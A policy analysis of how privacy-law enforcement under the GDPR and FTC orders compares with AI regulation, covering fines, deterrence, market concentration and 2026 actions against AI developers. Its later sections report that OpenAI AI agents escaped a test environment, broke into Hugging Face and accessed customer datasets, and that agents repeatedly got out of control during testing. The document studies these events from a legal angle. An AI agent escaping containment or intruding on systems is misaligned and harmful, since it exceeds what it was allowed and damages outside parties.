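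The AI Office may also be understaffed. It had about 125 staff in 2025 for all its work, compared with 295 at the DPC. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small and cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

Giving the job to a single body also has a political drawback: if the US government wants the EU to be lenient with American developers, it now has to persuade only one institution. That institution, the Commission, also negotiates trade with the United States, whereas national privacy authorities are legally independent. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension.

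### When does a fine deter?

In the simplest model, a fine deters a violation when the fine times the chance of paying it is greater than the gain. A €100 million fine with a one-in-four chance of payment deters only violations worth less than €25 million. Delay weakens deterrence further. If a company can earn 8% a year on its money and pays no interest during a six-year appeal, a €100 million fine costs it the equivalent of only about €63 million paid immediately.

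By this reasoning, the €390 million fine over Meta's advertising was a weak deterrent. Spread over the 55 months between the complaints and the decision, it comes to about €7 million a month. Meta's worldwide revenue in 2022 averaged more than a thousand times that each month. Even if Meta had been certain it would have to pay, relying on the contract would have been worthwhile if it brought in slightly more advertising revenue than asking for consent.

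In TikTok's case the order mattered more than the fine. TikTok told the court that moving its data work out of China would cost billions of dollars. It had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but if the estimate is right, paying the €530 million fine and carrying on would have been cheaper than moving the work, so only the order could have changed its behaviour.

Meta accounts for about 70% of all Irish fines by value. That share is not strong evidence that fines fail to deter Meta, because nearly all the conduct in those cases began before the DPC had fined any Meta company. It will be hard to tell whether the fines have changed Meta's later decisions until the DPC has investigated those too. The threat of fines may also have made other firms more careful, an effect that a tally of fines cannot measure.

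For large developers, the AI Act's main cap is 3% of worldwide turnover. Mondaq gives the same cap for developers that withhold information, which matches the text of Article 101, though Christoph gives 1%. The American state laws set their caps in dollars. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts the legislature originally passed.

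For a developer with revenue of $47 billion a year, which is about the size that Anthropic reached in 2026, the caps look like this:

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.41 billion | 11 days |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 34 minutes |
| SB 53, or RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |

Suppose this developer skips a safety test and so releases a model a month early, and the model brings in a tenth of the developer's revenue. The extra month is worth about $390 million in sales. Ignoring the developer's costs, the maximum AI Act fine would deter it only if it saw at least a 28% chance of having to pay. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if payment were certain. State prosecutors could count several violations, but they would need almost 400 $1 million violations to match the gain.

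The AI Act's cap on fines is also a weaker deterrent than it looks. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and Meta's record €1.2 billion fine was only a little over a quarter of what the GDPR allowed. The AI Act also bases the cap on turnover in the previous financial year, while AI developers' revenue has been multiplying several times within a year. If the developer in the example had earned only $10 billion in the previous financial year, the cap would be $300 million, less than it gained by skipping the test.

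The Commission is better placed than Ireland to collect its fines. A company that appeals against a Commission fine normally has to pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, so it gains less by dragging out the case. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model. For a company that earns $47 billion a year, losing European customers for a few months could easily cost more than the largest possible fine. The state laws carry small fines and no comparable power, so they would have to rely mainly on publicity and developers' fear of lawsuits. American regulators can get large sums when the law and the facts allow it, as the FTC did in 2019 with its $5 billion penalty against Facebook, which was more than all the Irish fines so far combined.

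### Is the AI Act spreading as the GDPR did?

Since the GDPR, Brazil, Thailand, China and India have passed broad data-protection laws that share much of its structure. The EU gave other countries a practical reason to follow it, because companies can transfer personal data freely to a country whose protection the Commission has judged adequate. Japan, for example, added stricter rules for European data before it got this status in 2019. Some companies also found it simpler to treat all customers alike. Microsoft extended the GDPR's main rights to its customers worldwide in 2018.

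The GDPR was not the only reason other countries adopted privacy laws. Many had already copied the EU's older privacy law of 1995, and scandals over Facebook's handling of data increased the demand for new rules. Countries that followed the GDPR did not always copy its penalties. Brazil caps fines at 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais (about $10 million) per violation.

Some countries have imitated the AI Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, and Vietnam passed a law with risk categories in December 2025. But South Korea's maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The AI Act also doesn't offer countries that adopt similar rules any benefit comparable to free data transfers, and the EU has postponed its own duties for high-risk systems, the part of the Act that these laws most resemble.

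The rules for frontier developers may spread more easily through the companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, under which developers of the most capable models write a safety framework. California and New York require similar documents, so a developer can reuse much of the work. It is unclear how much of this similarity comes from the AI Act, because several developers had published safety frameworks before any of these laws required them.

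## Did privacy law strengthen the largest firms?

Privacy law probably strengthened the largest firms a little, and mostly for a short time. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites dropped many of their suppliers but usually kept Google and Facebook, and investors backed fewer young European companies. But most of the change in suppliers had disappeared by the end of the year, and nobody has shown that the law gave the largest firms lasting market power. Opponents of AI safety rules predict a similar effect on AI start-ups.

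### The fixed-cost argument

Some compliance costs hardly depend on a firm's size. A company with ten thousand customers needs a privacy policy, a lawyer to check it and a procedure for deleting data, much as a company with ten million does. Complying with a uniform rule therefore takes a larger share of the smaller firm's revenue.

Suppose a privacy law costs every maker of sleep-tracking apps €200,000 a year, and that each firm used to keep 8% of its revenue as profit:

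| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €2 million | €2 billion |
| Profit before the law | €160,000 | €160 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 10% | 0.01% |
| Profit after the law | Loss of €40,000 | €159.8 million |

At first the law makes both firms poorer. But if two such small firms close and their customers move to the large one, the large firm earns another €320,000, which more than covers its own compliance costs. Only then has the law strengthened it. Evidence that small firms pay proportionally more therefore does not show that the law strengthened large firms, unless small firms also close or never start and large firms gain from their absence.

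In practice, compliance costs are only partly fixed. Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites industry estimates of about €1.7 million for a small or medium-sized firm and over €70 million for a large one. The large firm pays about 40 times as much, so compliance takes a smaller share of its revenue only if that revenue is more than 40 times as large. Google and Meta certainly meet that condition, and the GDPR applies to firms of any size.

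### Why websites kept Google

Most websites rely on outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors or play videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used, from two days before the GDPR took effect until December 2018. They connected through France so that the websites would treat them as visitors with GDPR rights.

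Within about a week, the average number of suppliers per website had fallen by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Concentration rose by 17% on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the suppliers' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index started low and rose only from 146 to 171, but that figure combines very different services. In advertising alone, it rose by 25%. When a website had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among suppliers other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell.

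Fixed compliance costs do not explain this well, because the smaller suppliers had not gone bankrupt within a week. Websites chose to drop them, perhaps because a large supplier offered a better product or seemed less likely to get the website into legal trouble. A small supplier could have lost customers this way even if compliance had cost it nothing. Consent screens do not seem to have been the cause either, since concentration rose almost as much on websites without a consent tool as on those with one.

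By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to about their pre-GDPR levels. Advertising was the main exception, with 6% fewer suppliers per website and 6% more concentration than before the law. These later figures are less reliable than the early ones because many websites outside Europe also changed their practices, which left no clean comparison group. The use of suppliers had also been growing before the law and might have grown further without it.

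The recovery may also reflect weak enforcement. According to Johnson and colleagues, European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites had time to learn that they could go back to their old suppliers. If so, faster enforcement would have protected privacy better but might also have made Google's gain last longer.

A separate study by Peukert and co-authors, using data collected from the United States, also found that concentration rose and that Google played a dominant part. But both studies count websites, and neither shows that Google charged higher prices or earned more because of the law.

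### Did the GDPR kill a third of all apps?

The largest estimate of harm comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps then fell by 47%.

Janßen and colleagues explain that developers build an app only if they expect its revenue to exceed its cost. The GDPR raised the cost and reduced what apps could earn from advertising, so developers dropped some ideas. Because developers are poor at predicting hits, the ideas they dropped included good ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of launches. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimate that consumer surplus, the value people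 get from apps beyond what they pay, would eventually be 32% lower than without the GDPR.

These figures are probably too high. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, point out that the study has no control group and leaves out a key variable. Google announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and in 2018 it carried out the first large clear-out in its app store's history. Apple had always removed old apps, and its App Store saw no comparable drop in 2018, although the GDPR applied there too. The clear-out explains the disappearing apps better than it explains the missing launches, but Google had also begun to review new apps more strictly.

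A survey by Janßen and colleagues suggests that the law had some effect. Of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed. The survey misses developers who had already left the business. Even so, these answers do not easily explain the loss of a third of all apps worldwide.

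### Investment in start-ups

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared monthly venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States between January 2014 and April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals fell 26.1% relative to US deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). For companies up to three years old, the fall was 30.3%.

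This method could exaggerate the damage. If an investor backed a start-up in Denver instead of one in Lyon, the comparison would count the switch twice, as one fewer deal in Europe and one more in America. However, a comparison with countries outside both the EU and the United States gave similar results, so double counting is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

In a follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6%. Deals led by European investors fell by about 13%, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. American investors also joined more deals as junior partners of a European investor.

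Fixed costs cannot explain why American investors pulled back more, because a start-up pays the same to comply whoever finances it. A more likely reason is that the Americans found it harder to judge how European regulators would interpret the new law. That disadvantage should shrink as regulators and courts settle the law's meaning. The study cannot show whether it did, because its data end in 2019.

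Fewer start-ups could mean fewer future rivals for Google and Meta. But neither study followed the start-ups that failed to get money, so it is unclear how many would have become serious competitors.

### How expensive was the law for ordinary firms?

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues found in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026) that EU firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to comparable US firms. They calculate that firms behaved as if data had become 22% more expensive. But data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

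That is much less than critics of the GDPR usually suggest, but it doesn't refute the fixed-cost argument. The estimate is based on how much data firms gave up. A fixed lawyer's fee gives a firm no reason to store less data, so this method would probably miss it. An average across firms can also be low even when the smallest are in serious trouble.

Firms that depended on tracking people lost less than one might expect. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied an intermediary in the online travel business. After the GDPR, it could observe 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could track the remaining ones for longer, and they became more valuable to advertisers, which made up for part of the loss. The remaining data probably became more accurate because people who disliked tracking could now refuse it. Previously, they had been deleting their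 cookies, the small files that identify a browser, so each of them kept reappearing as a new customer.

### Privacy gains and Europe's older problems

None of these studies puts a value on the privacy that people gained. An economist may see a 26% fall in data storage as lost productivity, but it also leaves less data for thieves to steal. The estimated 32% loss to app users includes the apps they never got to try but leaves out any benefit from the remaining apps becoming less intrusive. Janßen and colleagues did observe that improvement, though part of it continued an earlier trend. The value of privacy is hard to measure because most people do not know who has their data or what it is used for, so they cannot easily say what they would pay to keep it private.

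Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that Europe's lag in technology has other causes: a market divided by different national laws and languages, scarce funding for new companies, bankruptcy law that is hard on founders who fail, and fewer skilled immigrants than the United States attracts. Data on venture capital support her point about funding. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to Jia and colleagues. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11.

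Bradford's argument is a good answer to the claim that the GDPR is why Europe has no Google, since Google was dominant long before the law took effect in 2018. It is weaker against the investment studies, because they measure a change after that date, and Europe's older problems existed both before and after it. A shortage of European money may even have made the GDPR more harmful by leaving start-ups more dependent on the American investors who pulled back.

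### Do size thresholds protect small AI developers?

The main AI laws try to avoid this problem by exempting small developers from some or all requirements. The most common test for exemption is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No threshold |
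| California's SB 53, full duties | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million a year |
| New York's RAISE Act, full duties | Above 10²⁶ | Above $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Above 10²⁶ | Heavier duties for developers that earn and spend more |

These thresholds mostly answer the simple fixed-cost objection. A start-up that adapts someone else's model for dentists will not have to write a safety framework under any of these laws. The burden is still uneven among the firms that must comply, but it is unlikely to decide which of them survive. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue spends 1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $47 billion spends about 0.01%.

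A revenue threshold protects small firms best, but it would exempt a new developer that raised several billion dollars and trained a dangerous model before selling anything. The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting duty, which depends on compute alone, would partly close this gap.

A fixed compute threshold can become too broad or too narrow over time. As chips get cheaper, smaller firms will cross it. Developers have also learned to improve a model by letting it reason for longer before answering, which uses computing power after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that a threshold based on training may then miss some capable models, and that regulators may have to deal with many more companies. The European Commission can update its threshold, but each change will move some developers into or out of the stricter regime.

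Customers may still prefer the largest suppliers, as websites did in 2018, even if a threshold exempts smaller firms from regulation. A bank that wants to use an AI model may feel safer with a developer that publishes a safety framework and passes an annual audit. A smaller competitor exempt from both requirements could lose the contract as a result. A cheaper, simpler voluntary standard for small developers could reduce this problem.

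### Would AI be concentrated anyway?

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. Training a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little, so the developer with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Scarce chips, data and engineers also make it harder for new firms to enter.

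On this view, safety rules add little to a barrier to entry that is already very high. If it costs $2 billion to train a leading model and bring it to market, few investors who could provide that sum would be put off by another $20 million for compliance. They might be put off by a rule that could delay the release for a year, so uncertain approval procedures are a bigger risk to new developers than paperwork.

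Abbott and Marar (2025), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, see a much more competitive market, and expect that privacy rules modelled on the GDPR would reduce competition. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead in September 2023, but Korinek and Vipra, in a later article, count sixteen laboratories that had produced better models by November 2024. This fits their theory better than it first seems to, because they had predicted intense competition behind the frontier, and a model that beats GPT-4 twenty months after its release may still be well behind the best. Chatbots running on OpenAI's models also had nearly three-quarters of the market in January 2025.

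If AI does become more concentrated, people could easily blame the rules for something that the cost of training would have caused anyway. Concentration may also have some safety advantages. Vipra and Korinek note that developers facing less competition may be less tempted to rush out products, although a fault in one very widely used model could do damage throughout the economy.

### Do leading developers want rules to keep rivals out?

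Vipra and Korinek list strategic lobbying as one way a leading developer could protect its position. OpenAI was calling for more regulation of AI in 2023, when it had the strongest model. It is reasonable to suspect that a leading developer wants rules in order to hold back competitors, and the same suspicion has come up in the 2026 dispute over an antitrust waiver for AI developers. But a leading developer may also fear that less careful competitors will undercut it, or that an accident at another company will turn the public against all of them. It may also believe that the technology is dangerous.

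A firm's public statements and later gains in market share are not enough to tell which of these motives it had. Google gained from the GDPR in 2018, at least for a while, but that does not show that it had wanted the law. The best evidence would be internal documents showing that managers supported a proposed rule because they expected its costs to hurt rivals more than their own company.

Without such documents, the details of a company's lobbying are more informative than its general support for regulation. A developer that wants to keep out competitors has reason to oppose exemptions for small firms, to ask for a licence that newcomers must obtain before training a model, and to seek exceptions for models already on the market. Support for a law like SB 53 is weak evidence of that aim, because the law spares nearly every start-up, though it could still burden a mid-sized rival that has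 just crossed the thresholds. Researchers could test whether the thresholds discourage growth by checking whether unusually many developers stay just below 10²⁶ operations or $500 million in revenue.

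## What did the US Federal Trade Commission's orders achieve, and can they reach AI developers?

The FTC's privacy orders made repeat violations expensive but did not reliably prevent them. Facebook, Google and Twitter all agreed to such orders and later paid penalties for violating them. The agency can use the same powers against an AI developer that misleads people about its safety measures or runs its tests carelessly. It would struggle to stop a developer that is open about taking a large risk, at least until someone has been hurt.

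### How a ban on deception became privacy law

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The FTC fills part of the gap with Section 5, which has banned unfair or deceptive practices since 1938. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, whether or not the company meant to mislead them. So when websites began to publish privacy policies in the 1990s, the FTC could treat a company's failure to follow its own policy as deception.

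In 2002 the FTC applied this reasoning to security in a case against the drug maker Eli Lilly, which had promised confidentiality to people who signed up for email reminders to take their medicine, then sent a message that showed 669 of them each other's addresses. For firms that promise nothing, the FTC turned to its authority over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2005 the agency used this test alone against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, whose weak security had let thieves copy customers' card details.

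A case usually begins with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. Most companies settle and accept a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek a civil penalty if the company then breaks the order.

Suppose a maker of baby monitors falsely claims to encrypt its video. The first time, the FTC issues an order but no fine. If the company later makes the same claim to 1,000 new customers, each sale may count as a separate violation of the order. At the current maximum of $53,088 per violation, the company could owe about $53 million.

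The FTC can seek penalties without an earlier order where it has written a specific rule. Its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took effect in 2024. By October 2026 the agency had completed 14 cases that produced more than $80 million for consumers, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026). But such rules are slow to write. The FTC began work on a general privacy and security rule in August 2022, but that work did not produce one.

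### Facebook's two orders

Facebook told users they could let only their friends see what they posted, but apps those friends used could collect it too. In December 2009 it also made some private information public, including lists of friends, without asking users. The FTC's resulting order, which became final in August 2012, banned misleading privacy claims, required clear consent before Facebook shared more than a user's settings allowed, and made the company run a privacy programme with outside checks every two years.

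According to the government's later complaint, Facebook was again misleading users about their friends' apps within about four months. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million people through a personality quiz that about 270,000 of them had installed. The FTC had described this weakness, which let apps collect data about people who had not installed them, in its original case against Facebook.

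In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. Its board had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, whom Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could not remove with his own votes. Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers had to certify every quarter that Facebook was obeying the order, and they could personally face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch.

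The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. Rohit Chopra objected that it left Facebook free to collect as much data as before and protected its executives from liability for what they had already done. Rebecca Slaughter would have taken Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. The majority replied that a trial would have taken years and probably won less. Settling was a reasonable choice financially, but a trial might have revealed who at Facebook knew about the violations.

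Facebook's shares rose 1.8% on the day the press reported the size of the penalty. Facebook had warned investors in April that it might have to pay up to $5 billion, so the rise is better evidence that they had expected the penalty than that it was too small, as critics concluded. The penalty was still more than a fifth of the company's profit for 2018.

Google and Twitter paid far less for their repeat violations than Facebook did:

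| Company | First order | Later violation | Penalty | Time to earn it, at the previous year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 | Told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies, then did | $22.5 million, August 2012 | 5 hours |
| Facebook | August 2012 | Misled users about what apps could collect | $5 billion, July 2019 | 33 days |
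| Twitter | March 2011 | Used phone numbers and email addresses given for security to target advertising | $150 million, May 2022 | 11 days |

The clearest achievement of the first orders is that without them the FTC probably could not have obtained a civil penalty in any of these cases. It is much harder to tell whether they also made the companies more careful. Meta said in 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, but spending is weak evidence of better conduct. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of violating the newer order as well, which Meta denied. There is also no good comparison group, because the FTC had put most of Facebook's American rivals, including Snapchat, under similar orders.

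Google, Meta and X (formerly Twitter) are still under these orders, and each either develops AI or has ties to a company that does. The FTC could therefore penalise them for a first misuse of personal data in an AI product. OpenAI and Anthropic are not under such orders.

### What the courts allow

Two appeals courts have tested the FTC's power over security. Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole more than 619,000 customers' card details. Wyndham argued that the FTC's power over unfair practices did not cover security and that nobody had told it what standard to meet. In 2015 one of the appeals courts rejected both arguments, so the FTC can act against careless security without first writing a rule.

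The FTC ordered LabMD, a small medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme after an employee installed file-sharing software that exposed a document with details of about 9,300 patients. In 2018 an appeals court struck down the order because it did not say what LabMD had to do or stop doing, so a judge would have had no standard for deciding whether the company had obeyed. The FTC has since written more specific orders, with duties such as encrypting certain data.

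The Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *AMG Capital* was a bigger setback for the agency. For decades the FTC had asked courts to make companies give back money they had gained illegally, and this had returned $11.2 billion to consumers in five years. The justices ruled unanimously that the provision the FTC relied on allowed only court orders against future conduct. The FTC can still recover money for consumers if a company breaks a specific rule, or after a slower process in which the agency must show that the conduct was plainly dishonest.

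The agency has also become less independent. In 1935, the Supreme Court held that the president could not dismiss FTC commissioners merely over policy. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Slaughter in March 2025, and that September the Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

By July 2026 a commission designed for five people was voting 2 to 0. Chopra and Slaughter dissented from the Facebook settlement and explained in public what a tougher one would have looked like. A settlement with an AI developer might now go through without anyone inside the agency doing the same. Commissioners who fear dismissal also have a reason to go easy on companies the president favours, or hard on those he doesn't.

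### Orders to delete a model

Since 2019 the FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete both the data they wrongly obtained and the algorithms they built with it. The first such order was against Cambridge Analytica, which was already bankrupt. In 2021 the agency made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built with children's data. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid received a similar order in 2023 after its face-recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

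These orders take away what the company gained from the violation, and they are specific enough to avoid the problem in LabMD. But the FTC mostly relies on a sworn statement that the company has deleted everything. An inspector can check that a file is gone from a particular server, but cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. It is also unclear how far the order should extend. A developer may have used the banned model to write training examples for the next one, which would then contain some of what the first had learned but none of the original data.

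Researchers can test whether a model appears to have memorized particular records. A positive result may be good evidence that the developer used those records, but a negative result proves little, because models don't memorize most of their training data. The best check would be the developer's own records of which data and older models it used to build each new model.

The FTC has based its deletion orders on how companies obtained their data. If a developer trained a model lawfully and it then broke into another company's servers, these cases would not support an order to delete the model.

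### The 2026 investigation

Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, used to argue for leaving AI companies alone. In 2024 he voted against an order penalising Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because the agency had not shown that the tool itself caused substantial harm. The FTC cancelled that order under his leadership at the end of 2025.

The AI agents that escaped in summer 2026 seem to have changed FTC chairman Ferguson's priorities more than his legal theory, since this time there were identifiable victims. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson told a Reuters event on 25 September that a company is responsible for what its agents do. He compared an agent to a tool that does what somebody tells it to do. He opposed new laws for the moment and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan reads this as a de facto federal standard for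 keeping detailed logs, which goes too far because a chairman's remark isn't binding. Still, a company that cannot show what its agents did will find it harder to defend itself.

Ferguson agrees with Slaughter on this point. According to Andrews, in *With AI, FTC vows not to repeat privacy mistakes*, Slaughter told an FTC summit in January 2024 that there was "no AI exception to the law". She also said that regulators had fallen behind on privacy and should act earlier on AI.

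The FTC confirmed on 30 September, a day after the White House accord, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. It had opened the inquiry over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the inquiry the first major US regulatory action since the incidents. The inquiry also covers METR, a research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse the incidents.

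On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to the news site Infobae. The request for marketing material suggests that the agency is considering a deception case, in which it would need to compare what the companies said with what they knew.

On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. On the same day, Anthropic published its application to list its shares, in which it told investors that the investigation could lead to substantial costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, so this is weak evidence of what the FTC will do. By 4 November the agency had not brought a case against either developer.

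If the FTC follows its usual sequence, even a successful case would probably end in an order without a civil penalty. Facebook's penalty came almost seven years after its first order. AI developers would release many generations of models in that time.

### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Florida is trying to hold Altman personally responsible, which the FTC declined to do with Zuckerberg.

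On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They say OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although the chatbot reinforced delusions and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had added protections for young people, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* Some of the states also want OpenAI to delete personal information it allegedly collected from minors.

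In their boldest request, the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to CNA's *Eight US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*. An order in those words would have the same defect as the LabMD order, because researchers do not agree on how to measure alignment and a judge could hardly tell whether OpenAI had complied. A ban on letting a model change its own training code without a named person's approval would be much easier to enforce, though it would cover less.

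California sued OpenAI on 16 November after about 700 of the company's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

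Unlike the FTC, California can seek penalties for a first violation. It wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If the court counts each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalty is $400,000. If it counts one violation by each entity for every Californian who read a misleading statement, and a million did, the maximum is $5 billion. State courts have accepted large counts before. Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million over misleading marketing of pelvic implants because the court counted individual marketing materials and messages as separate violations.

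No court has yet ruled on California's claims against OpenAI, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted when the state filed its suit.

### Which safety claims could be deceptive?

The best case against a company rests on a specific claim it has made about what it is doing now. California says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. The company's logs should show who was watching the agents in July and what they saw. If nobody noticed the escape for days, that assurance looks hard to defend, although its exact wording will matter.

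Published counts of incidents are harder to judge. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told California's investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Disclosing only 27 was deceptive if OpenAI presented them as a complete list, but it may have been innocent if the list covered only cases that affected outsiders or if OpenAI discovered the rest later.

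Promises about the future are an even weaker basis for FTC action. A developer that says it will test every model before release has misled people if it never intended to, or if it claims to follow the policy while ignoring it. But it can usually change a voluntary policy if it announces the change first. Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to enforce the commitments in the White House accord, but some of these are only aims, which a company can miss without having lied.

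General praise for a product is the weakest basis for a claim. Iowa accuses OpenAI of portraying ChatGPT as a tool that puts safety first, according to Qazinform's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*, but courts tend to treat such phrases as ordinary sales talk. The states have a better argument where OpenAI described ChatGPT as suitable for teenagers, because parents can rely on that when deciding whether to let their children use it.

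The FTC would also have to show that a claim mattered to consumers. Somebody who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday probably did not choose it because of how OpenAI isolates its cyber tests. An unfairness case may fit the escaped agents better, since Hugging Face's customers could not have protected themselves by reading anything OpenAI published. The agents accessed five of those customers' datasets, and Wyndham supports a case against careless security, but the FTC would have difficulty proving that the access caused consumers substantial harm.

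Deception law can also make companies less informative. A company can reduce its legal risk by keeping its privacy policy vague, and an AI developer can do so by publishing no safety promises. California's SB 53 partly solves this by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the state can act without showing that a customer was misled.

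### Dangers that consumer law does not reach

The FTC said in August 2026 that Congress had not authorised it to ban personalised pricing outright, only to act where the practice is deceptive or unfair, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026). Similarly, it has no general power to license AI models or to decide which ones are too dangerous to build.

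Section 5 covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC can sometimes act before harm occurs. But suppose a developer accurately discloses a 1% chance that its next model will help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has not deceived anyone, so the FTC would have to show that the project is unfair. That would mean persuading a court that the 1% estimate is realistic and that the model's benefits do not outweigh the risk. Ferguson's objection to the Rytr order suggests that he would not try, particularly when the harm depends on a third party misusing the model.

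A model that a developer uses only internally is harder for the FTC to reach, because it has no customers and the developer may have said nothing about it. If a foreign government steals the model, the victims may be people who have never heard of the developer.

Prosecutors may also be unable to use the main federal hacking statute against a developer whose staff did not intend their AI agents to attack anyone. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in the autumn that the statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally.

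California and the eight states try to fill the gaps with public nuisance, an old doctrine against interfering with rights that a whole community shares. It applies even if no customer was misled, and it lets a court order a company to remove a danger. Its record against large companies is mixed. California used it to win a case over lead paint, and three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Two years later, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the doctrine did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California has a stronger case on that point because OpenAI's agents took harmful actions and were not merely sold. The doctrine will be harder to apply to a model that has not yet escaped.

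## Did outside auditors and monitors find what they were appointed to find?

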